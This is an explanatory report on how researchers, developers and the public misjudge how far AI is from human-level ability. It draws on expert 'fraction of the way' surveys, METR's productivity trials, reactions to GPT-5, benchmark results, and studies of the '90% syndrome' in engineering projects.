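Researchers who knew the same subject gave very different answers. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling. Faltings said computers had passed human level at it twenty years earlier, and Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since gone beyond it. But Rossi said the closely related field of constraint reasoning had come only 10% of the way. They may have had different tasks in mind, since a computer can beat people at filling in a huge timetable and still be poor at working out what the conditions should be. On language, Cardie answered 20% and Kautz 10%, which implies dates for reaching human level about a century apart.

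Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, gave an answer that AI Impacts could not turn into a percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that computers far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. His answer is probably more informative than a percentage, because anyone could later check each part.

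### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers in writing about progress in their own fields. Respondents named the research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then considered three levels of progress: A, where the area stood when they started; B, where it stood at the time of the survey; and C, where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". The survey asked "What fraction of the distance" from A to C "have we come so far", and whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

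The calculation was the same as for Hanson's survey, except that it used each respondent's own years in the area instead of his fixed twenty. AI Impacts left out people who said their area had already come 100% of the way or more, which left 107 of 111 answers. The median wait was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Year |
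|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years | 2052 |
| Narrower areas | 70 | 44 years | 2064 |

People who named machine learning or deep learning as their area gave answers that implied an earlier date than those of people who named something narrower, such as robotics. AI Impacts points out that the broader field should have the later date if human-level machine learning requires human-level performance in every part of it. However, the difference is only 12 years, and the group sizes AI Impacts gives add up to 139, more than the 107 answers it used, so this result deserves little weight.

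Some respondents also estimated directly when HLMI would arrive. Their median was 40 years from 2016, the same as the fractions imply, although a different wording of the question produced a much later date. The agreement suggests that the fractions were not random guesses. It is weaker evidence that the fractions were accurate, because researchers who expect HLMI in about 40 years may choose a fraction that fits.

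AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Some of these subfields are tasks, such as speech recognition, and others are methods, such as Bayesian learning. If one method works for most tasks, AI could become generally capable while most of the other methods are still far from human level. AI could also need a subfield that does not exist yet, in which case the median would give too early a date.

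### Why more experienced researchers implied later dates

Hanson suggested that his survey gave a later date because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 results partly support him. The eight respondents with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years, six times as long as newer researchers did. The sample is small, but respondents with at least ten years of experience also implied a long wait.

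AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have happened recently, so newer researchers saw mainly the fast part, while veterans averaged it with many slow years. Or newer researchers may overestimate how much recent progress matters. In favour of the first explanation, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, compared with 10% who said the first half.

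Late progress seems less satisfying as a full explanation once the waits are converted back into percentages. A researcher with five years in an area would have to answer about 15% to imply the newer group's median wait, and one with twenty years would have to answer about 12% to imply the veterans'. If those cases are typical, both groups gave nearly the same percentage for very different lengths of time. But the veterans' twenty years include the last five, so a veteran who agreed with the newer researchers about those five years should have reported at least as large a percentage, however little happened earlier. Late progress can explain the whole gap in waits only if almost nothing happened in the first fifteen years. That may be how it looked in areas that neural networks transformed after 2012, but it is hard to believe of machine learning in general.

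Perhaps people say "10 or 15%" to mean that there has been some progress and there is a long way to go, and don't adjust the number much for the length of the period. The calculation alone would then create the experience gap. If two people give the same fraction but one has worked in the field four times as long, the formula produces a wait four times as long from that person's answer, even if both have the same view of the field.

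A later survey gives some support to this explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared the HLMI dates that researchers gave directly in 2023 and found no significant effect of time in the field. Each of the four experience groups had only 36 to 65 people, so the survey could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a sixfold one. When asked directly for a date, veterans don't seem to expect HLMI to take much longer than less experienced researchers do.

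Hanson's sample also included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers did not cover. But the typical fractions in the two surveys were closer than the dates suggest. A researcher with twenty years in the field would have needed to answer about 12% to imply the median date in the 2016 survey, and most of Hanson's respondents said 5 or 10%. At fractions this small, such a gap can shift the implied date by two centuries.

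### The question since 2016

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeats the fraction question word for word, but AI Impacts left the answers off its results page. The group asked the question again in 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in October 2025. The median extrapolation was 19 years, not far from the 24 years researchers gave when asked about HLMI directly.

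The true median wait may be even shorter than 19 years. Grace and colleagues describe dividing respondents' time in the area by the fraction covered, which gives the total time from when they started, not the time remaining. Respondents had spent a median of five years in their area. If the calculation did not subtract those years, a respondent with five years' experience and a projection of 19 years would have only 14 left to wait.

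Between 2016 and 2023, the implied date moved from 2056 to 2042 or a little earlier. Part of the shift could come from advances such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the share of newcomers also rises when a field grows quickly, and if they give roughly the same percentages as veterans, the median wait falls even when nobody's opinion has changed. A fairer comparison would follow the same people or compare groups with equal experience.

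AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon".

### Compound growth

Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, wrote an objection to Hanson's method based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future of AI. Xu's example is a $1 investment that grows by 10% a year. It takes 217 years to reach $1 billion but only 24 more to reach $10 billion. An investor who measures progress in dollars will think, after 217 years, that the investment is a tenth of the way to $10 billion. If the investor assumes that progress will continue at the same speed, they will expect it to take 2,174 years in total, about nine times too long.

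The investor could instead measure progress in factors of ten. There are ten of them between $1 and $10 billion, so the investment is a tenth of the way there when it reaches $10, after about 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right answer of 241 years. The constant-speed formula works in this unit because the investment takes the same time to grow by each factor of ten. With $500 million, the investor is 5% of the way to $10 billion in dollars but 87% of the way in years.

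Computing power for AI has grown in much the same way, by a factor of about a thousand over the twenty years that Hanson's respondents were considering. If progress stayed constant while computing grew that fast, extrapolating it for centuries assumes that the growth in computing continues too. Xu calculated what 372 more years of that growth would mean.

The price of a given amount of computation had been falling tenfold about every 7.7 years, so over 372 years it would fall by a factor of about 10^48. The world economy, growing at 3.5% a year, would multiply the money available by about 10^5. Together these increase the computation that somebody could afford for one training run by about 10^53. GPT-3, then near the frontier, had taken about 10^23 basic arithmetic operations to train, so the AI of 2392 would use

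10^23 × 10^53 = 10^76 operations.

Xu left out the growing share of the economy that goes into AI, which would raise the total further. Even without it, no conventional computer could do that many operations with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. The total also far exceeds estimates of the computation in all of evolution, which produced human intelligence. By comparison, Cotra's forecast put transformative AI about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute away in 2020. Xu concluded that nobody should believe a requirement of 53 orders of magnitude, and that something must be wrong with the extrapolation.

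The shorter estimates give more plausible results. By the same method, 142 years implies about 10^43 operations, which is close to the evolutionary estimates and still looks too high. The overall median of 36 years implies only about 10^28. But the researchers in the 2016 survey had recently seen the computation used in the largest training runs grow about tenfold a year, far faster than falling prices and economic growth could explain. If their rate of progress depended on that growth, another 30 years at the same rate would require 30 more orders of magnitude of computation, which nobody could pay for.

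Xu's explanation is that people give most weight to the last few factors of ten when they judge progress. He compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are smaller by less than a factor of ten. Most people would say that an AI as capable as a chimpanzee was much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans. An expert could likewise be right that language technology had come only 10% of the way in capability, even if most of the years of work were already over.

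### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The absurdity of 10^76 operations counts against Hanson's estimate only if computing power is the main limit on progress. Perhaps nobody would know how to build general AI even with unlimited computing power. If progress depends on ideas, and ideas come at a steady rate however fast computers are, having enough of them could take 372 years. Hanson can't easily use this defense, because he has argued that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting researchers try ideas that previously needed more computing power than they had.

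The AI Impacts surveys give some evidence of how much researchers thought AI progress depends on computing. They asked respondents how much less progress AI would have made if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far when counted in factors of ten. The median answer was 50% less in 2016 and 60% less in 2022. These answers roughly fit the view that each tenfold increase in computing brings the same amount of progress, since half as many increases would then bring half the progress. Anyone who holds that view and also believes that AI has come 5% of the way in twenty years must accept something like Xu's absurd total.

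But in 2016 researchers also thought that halving algorithmic progress would have reduced AI progress by 50%. In an earlier version of the 2023 survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) noted that respondents gave substantial weight to all five inputs they considered, including data and funding, which is evidence against cheap computing as the dominant cause. They also found so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspected some respondents had misunderstood the question.

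Computing, data and spending on AI all grew enormously over these decades, and progress that depends on any of them may slow when that growth slows. Xu's argument therefore also gives a reason to expect human-level AI later than the constant-speed formula predicts. If spending stops growing before AI reaches human level, the remaining factors of ten will take longer than the earlier ones did. The argument makes the 372-year estimate very hard to defend, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is close.

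### The same subfields in 2026

The constant-speed method failed most clearly on language. Cardie's answer put human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's in 2196. By 2026, models translate between most major languages, summarise long documents, hold extended conversations and answer difficult questions in many fields, often better than an educated person. They still make odd mistakes, but hundreds of millions of people now use them for the "deeper question answering" that Norvig thought had far to go in 2014.

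Cardie and Kautz may still have chosen the right fractions. If language processing had reached human level in 2026, Kautz's 10% in twenty years would still be correct provided that the speed of progress had doubled about every three years throughout. He had noticed an acceleration over the previous five years. An estimate of 10% in 2016 is therefore compatible with arrival in 2026 if progress keeps accelerating at that rate, or in 2196 if it continues at its average speed over those twenty years.

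Some other answers also now look misleading as guides to timing. Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way. Today a student can get patient tutoring in almost any school subject on a phone, although a good teacher does much more than answer questions. Mitchell's 5% was for analogical reasoning, and models have since done well on abstract puzzles like those in ARC, which test a closely related skill. The video program that impressed Hanson wrote a true sentence about a quarter of the time, while current models can write several mostly accurate paragraphs about an ordinary video.

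Robotics has moved less. Dollar's estimate for grasping was under 1%, and robots probably remain well short of people at picking up and using whatever they find in an ordinary kitchen. Husfeldt's subfield is harder to judge. Models now explain their answers fluently, and the explanations have become far more helpful, but there may have been little progress in making them give the real reasons for the answers. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 only 20% of researchers gave better than even odds that users of AI in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices.

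Much of the progress in language, tutoring and puzzles came from the same family of models. Hanson's respondents judged each subfield separately, and probably none of them could have foreseen from within one subfield that a method from another would soon overtake the methods they used. This is a reason to expect that experts who extrapolate from their own area will sometimes be far too pessimistic, though it applies less to some areas, such as robotics.

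The answers to Hanson's follow-up question about speed were a better warning than the percentages. In 2012, all three people who answered it reported no acceleration. From 2014 to 2016, four of the six who answered said progress was speeding up, and three of those four placed the change within the previous few years. Their percentages, between 5 and 10%, were hardly different from those Hanson had heard in 2012.

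## Studies of how well people judge current AI systems

An estimate of how far AI systems are from general capability starts from a view of what they can do now. If that view is wrong, the estimate is probably wrong too, even if the reasoning is good. Researchers test these views by asking people what a model will get right, or how much it helps them, and comparing the answers with measurements.

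### Guessing from one answer to the next

Users can't try a model on everything, so they try a few things and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make these generalisations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people online to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, from school subjects and law to puzzles that were hard for models at the time. The survey produced 18,972 examples of how people generalise, and respondents did not know which model they were judging.

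When pairs of questions were chosen at random, seeing an AI system's answer to one usually did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom did not change what they expected in arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, they followed regular patterns, and a small language model learned to predict fairly well when this would happen. It predicted that a wrong answer changes people's expectations about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. People seemed to treat failure on an easy question as a sign that the system would fail harder ones, but to infer little from success on an easy question.

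It is sensible to expect a person who answers one question correctly to answer related ones correctly, but this expectation is often wrong for a language model. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly calculated a quantity in economics and then got a short sum wrong. It gave the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in another that was almost identical. Respondents who saw the correct answers had raised their estimates of how likely the model was to get the other questions right.

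Vafa and colleagues then scored how well human expectations fitted eight different models. If *b* is the chance a person gives the model, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. An α of 1 suits someone who would use a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. With scores rescaled to run from zero to one, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when α was 1 (0.569) and the worst when α was 99 (0.379). Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392 when α was 99. The paper concludes that when mistakes are serious, people can do worse with a more capable model because it gives them false confidence.

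The reversal is small and based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. The scores themselves are more worrying. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would have given it a better than 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The figure is about the same for all eight models.

The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which a more capable model misleads people more. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and get more wrong answers from it than from the first model, which they would have used only for arithmetic.

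These results come from models of 2023 and earlier, and each respondent saw only one answer before revising. Someone who uses a model daily has much more evidence, but later studies don't suggest that expertise makes people's predictions reliable. In a pilot reported in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in machine learning and language processing predicted models' test scores from written descriptions of the tests. They were off by 19.6 percentage points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average score every time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Carlini in which people did only marginally better than chance at predicting where GPT-4 would succeed. It also cites a study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

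Familiarity may help most when a system behaves as people expect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment comparing AI errors on easy and hard tasks, proposes that users can then generalise from fewer observations. Users take longer to learn how a system behaves when it fails at easy tasks and succeeds at hard ones.

### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

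Professional programmers should be much better placed than survey respondents to judge AI, since they use it on work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed. Economists and machine learning experts also forecast the result.

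| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from what the developers believed. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points even though they had just done the work.

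The developers could predict reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, both with AI and without. But they got the effect of AI backwards. To judge that effect, a developer has to compare the time a task took with AI to the time it would have taken without it, which was never observed. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

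METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The slowdown depended on the setting. These developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards and many unwritten conventions. The same tools could well have helped a newcomer or someone starting a small project.

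The trial is therefore weak evidence of how far AI had come. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself, though it tended to leave out documentation and tests. Even after such a large advance on the models of a year or two earlier, an expert who has to finish and check the agent's work may save no time.

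METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, since some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately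 chosen to favor high values.

So the 19% slowdown was already out of date by early 2026, even for most of the developers in whom METR had found it. The follow-up did not show whether developers still misjudged AI's effect on their speed, because it did not report a new comparison between what they believed and what METR measured. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had collected both beliefs and measurements from the same people, its own 2025 trial.

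Later surveys have produced much larger claims. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be true, because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week when the project hardly needed one. Anyone who judges AI by the hours it seems to save will then overrate its contribution.

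METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, though they may have corrected too far. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

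AI-written code also creates extra work for people other than the developer who produced it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted through May 2026 while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. Developers who finish early and don't see the extra time their colleagues spend on review will honestly report a gain.

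### GPT-5 and its predecessors

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI was helping them. In August 2025, a month after METR published that result, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people underrated it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects the reactions. *New Scientist* wrote that the model's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, wrote that GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine". Within two days of the release, David Sacks, the US president's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

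People used the release of GPT-5 to judge how much AI now improves from one model generation to the next, and the right comparison for that is with GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. Compared with its rivals, though, GPT-5 was a small step. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model was about level with Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions, did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC puzzles, and was in line with the existing trend in advanced mathematics.

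Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both. METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of task that a model completes half the time, grew by a factor of 36 in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It doubled about every six and a half months in the first period and slightly faster in the second.

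Epoch's test scores are weaker evidence that the two steps were the same size. For each step, Epoch looked for well-known tests on which the older model had done badly, and any real improvement will look large on such tests. It had little choice, because GPT-5's contemporaries had nearly perfect scores on most of the tests where GPT-3 had scored at all. The comparison shows that GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4, but not exactly how large.

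The *New Scientist* writer had relied on those older tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. GPT-4 had left only 14 points to gain, so no later model could match its 42-point improvement over GPT-3.

Everyday prompts have the same limit. In a standard model from educational testing, someone of ability *a* succeeds at a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*d*)). For example, three successive AI models might have abilities 0, 3 and 6, so that each improves on the last by the same amount, while one user's requests have difficulty 0 and another's have difficulty 6.

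| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Success on hard requests | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |

The user with easy requests sees a gain of 45 points and then a gain of 5, and concludes that progress has nearly stopped. The user with hard requests sees the same gains in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* quotes Altman as saying that month that models had "already saturated the chat use case". If he was right, most ChatGPT users could not notice an improvement from their ordinary questions, and they could easily mistake this for a limit of AI.

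Impressions can also exaggerate a small gain. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in January 2026 that he felt the November 2025 models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems suddenly became possible. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The user sees the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, although its success rate on each step has risen by less than one percentage point.

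Frequent releases also hide progress. A column in the Oman Observer, *How GPT-5 surprised me*, argues that OpenAI had "cannibalised the shock" of GPT-5 by releasing so many models since GPT-4, including the powerful o3 four months earlier. Users compare each release with the one before, so a 25-fold improvement that arrives in eight equal steps looks like an improvement of about 50% each time. Zvi, in *GPT-5*, likewise complains that people measuring progress since GPT-4 left out the gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

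GPT-4 looked like a huge advance partly because few other models were close to it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of test scores for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Many people therefore thought progress was slowing, but Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before.

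Measuring the remaining distance in model generations is also a problem because companies decide what counts as a generation. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which made large gains on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. GPT-5 would then have arrived eight months sooner and probably seemed more worthy of the name. According to Understanding AI, some disappointment was inevitable anyway because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been so consequential.

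### Opposite impressions of the same model

People disagree about the same model partly because its abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, which users can't locate in advance. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured some of these holes by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. For another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

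The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model's single answer is right. They also calculated how often at least one of 16 answers to a group, four per variant, is right, and how often all 16 are. The table shows the top five models and, for comparison, the twelfth.

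| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86% when they have to be right every time. This standard is harsh because a single wrong answer among a model's 24 in a group cuts its score for the whole group to a third, since the chance that four random answers to the variant with the wrong answer are all correct is 5/15. It also widens gaps that look minor on a single try. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 points behind in the last.

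People who tried one question from each group, also without tools, got 90.8% right, and all of the top five models did better than that on a single try. Nobody tested whether people can give 16 correct answers in a row, so the 86% figure doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models' error rates on ordinary requests are probably lower.

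On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst at mathematics, step-by-step procedures, reasoning and language, and best at vision. The models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% in mathematics and procedures and 83% in vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Someone who uses their own sense of difficulty to guess where these models will fail, roughly as people did in the study by Vafa and colleagues, would therefore tend to guess wrong.

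A mathematician who gives a model an open problem and sees it prove a theorem will probably think that AI is close to general capability. A parent who sees the same model miscount the keys on a ring in a photograph will probably think it is still far off. Both have seen something real, but each is judging the model's overall ability from one area when its abilities are uneven.

People may also need different things from a model. A mathematician can run it many times, check the results and keep the one proof that works, so the mathematician needs only the model's best result to be good. A company that wants AI to process invoices unattended needs even the worst result to be acceptable. Using the table, the mathematician would rate the models at or near 100%, while the company would rate the same models between 63% and 92%.

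People who ask the same kinds of questions can form different opinions of an AI system by chance alone. Suppose two people each try GPT-6.2 Astra on 20 random questions from this exam. Each has a 64% chance (0.978 to the power of 20) of seeing no mistakes, so in 46% of pairs, one person sees a perfect record and the other sees at least one absurd error. The person who saw the error is also more likely to revise their opinion, if people still react to failures as they did in 2024.

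Trying models from several companies helps people judge AI's capabilities less than it seems to. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but nearly always solved the other three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of 24 models on visual tasks, found that when five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. If five models share a weakness, their failures can look like independent signs that AI lacks something fundamental, when one improvement in vision might fix them all.

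Sometimes the two observers are using different systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35% of cases with little reasoning effort and in 68% at its highest setting. When GPT-5 launched, software chose which underlying model answered most users, often without their knowing. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, as saying that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that it could switch between them mid-conversation.

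## Records of engineering projects: how accurate "percent complete" is

Engineers report what percentage of a chip or program is finished, and once the project ends, anyone can work out what the percentage should have been. Estimates of how far AI is from general capability may take decades to check. Like AI researchers, these engineers are insiders judging work they know well.

Their reports often go wrong in the same way. A project gets about 90% of the way on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. Ford and Sterman write in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* that this pattern is common in software, construction, consumer electronics and semiconductors. A senior manager at one company told them that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%.

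### Two chip projects

Ford and Sterman studied two projects at a large American semiconductor company, which they call Rattlesnake and Python. The plan for Rattlesnake allowed 34 weeks for a single pass through design, layout, prototyping and testing. At the deadline the team appeared to have completed 79% of the work. Tests of the prototype then revealed major problems, and the designers had to revise the chip. Tests of the second prototype found more problems, and the team finished in week 81.

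Python stayed close to its schedule for the first 20 weeks but was 73% complete at its deadline in week 39. Progress then slowed from 1.8% a week to 0.9%, and the team finished in week 69. The table compares the time each project still needed at its deadline with the time the constant-speed formula predicts.

| | Rattlesnake | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 34 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Share complete at the deadline | 79% | 73% |
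| Further weeks needed at the average speed so far | 9 | 14 |
| Further weeks the project took | 47 | 30 |

A manager who projected the remaining time from the reported percentages and the average speed so far would have been wrong by a factor of five for Rattlesnake and two for Python. Ford and Sterman chose these projects to illustrate the syndrome, so they don't show how often it happens, only that a team can count itself well past 70% complete with half the project's time still ahead.

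### How finished work comes back

Suppose a designer completes part of a chip and a colleague checks it. If the colleague finds no fault, the manager counts the part as finished. But some parts pass because the colleague missed an error. Other engineers then draw the layout from the faulty design, make masks from the layout and build a prototype from the masks. Nobody discovers the resulting short circuit between two layers until somebody tests the prototype.

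When test engineers trace a fault to the design, they meet the designers to agree on what is wrong. The designers correct the part, check it again and release it. The layout, masks and prototype must then be redone before the test can be repeated. Each step takes a minimum amount of time, however many people are available, so Ford and Sterman expect little benefit from giving a late project more people and money.

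They built a simulation of this process and fitted it to the Python project. The simulated team did 55% more work than the project nominally required, and still delivered a chip with errors in 5% of the work. Companies often try to save time by overlapping phases, so that designers start before the specifications are complete. Increasing the overlap by half shortened the simulated project by 22%, but raised the remaining errors to 6.7% because people worked from information that later changed and checked less carefully.

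Cooper (1993), in *The rework cycle*, describes the same process with simpler accounting. Cooper was a consultant whose group had analysed 60 large commercial and military development projects. He calls the share of work that never needs redoing its "quality", and work that contains errors nobody has yet found "undiscovered rework". If a team gets a share *q* of its work right on each pass, including the passes that correct earlier mistakes, the total effort is

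1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

times the effort of doing everything once. A quality of 0.2 means doing the work five times over. Cooper's estimates ran from 0.9 to below 0.1. Commercial software, much of it adapted from earlier products, needed the least rework, and advanced military aircraft typically needed at least four full rounds of it. The larger the technological leap, the lower the quality was.

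In the simplest case, nobody finds errors until the first pass is over. A team that reports a share *r* complete has then done only *q* × *r* of the effort it will eventually need. With a quality of 0.78, a report of 90% means that 70% is done. The summary of Cooper's article gives these same figures, but the article itself puts the real share at 75 or 80% when 90% is reported. The remaining work should take about a ninth of the time already spent if 90% is done, but two to four times as long as that if only 70 to 80% is done.

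Reports from the middle of a project can be much further off. One of Cooper's clients had a thousand people developing a new system that seemed to be two-thirds to three-quarters complete. A year later, it still seemed to be about 70% complete, and the client called this the "lost year". Cooper concluded that the project had really been as little as 30% complete at the start of that year and about 60% complete at the end. The team had made a lot of progress, but it spent much of the year finding and correcting work it had already counted as complete.

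Someone watching the reported figure would have been too optimistic at the start of the lost year and could easily have become too pessimistic during it. Undiscovered rework makes the remaining distance look too short, and once the errors are found, the useful work of fixing them looks like a standstill. People who thought AI progress had stopped because a new release fixed old faults more than it added new abilities could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

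Cooper's curves come from simulations. He also says his sample leans towards troubled projects because managers rarely hire consultants for projects that are going smoothly. The gap between reported and real progress is probably smaller in a typical project than his benchmark implies.

### Poor visibility and concealment

Abdel-Hamid's *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (1988) traced the syndrome to two interacting causes in a simulation based on a NASA software project. The managers underestimated the size of the job, and they couldn't measure progress precisely because so little of it was visible.

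An unrealistic schedule and the lack of a direct measure of progress are worse together than either is alone. A team that can't tell how much of its software is finished may instead report the share of the schedule it has used. Suppose a job needs twenty months and the plan allows ten. After nine months the team reports 90%, though it is 45% of the way through. The team would notice the bad plan early if it could measure progress directly, and reporting the share of time used would do little harm if the plan were right. People who estimate the distance to general AI have neither a reliable plan nor a direct measure of progress.

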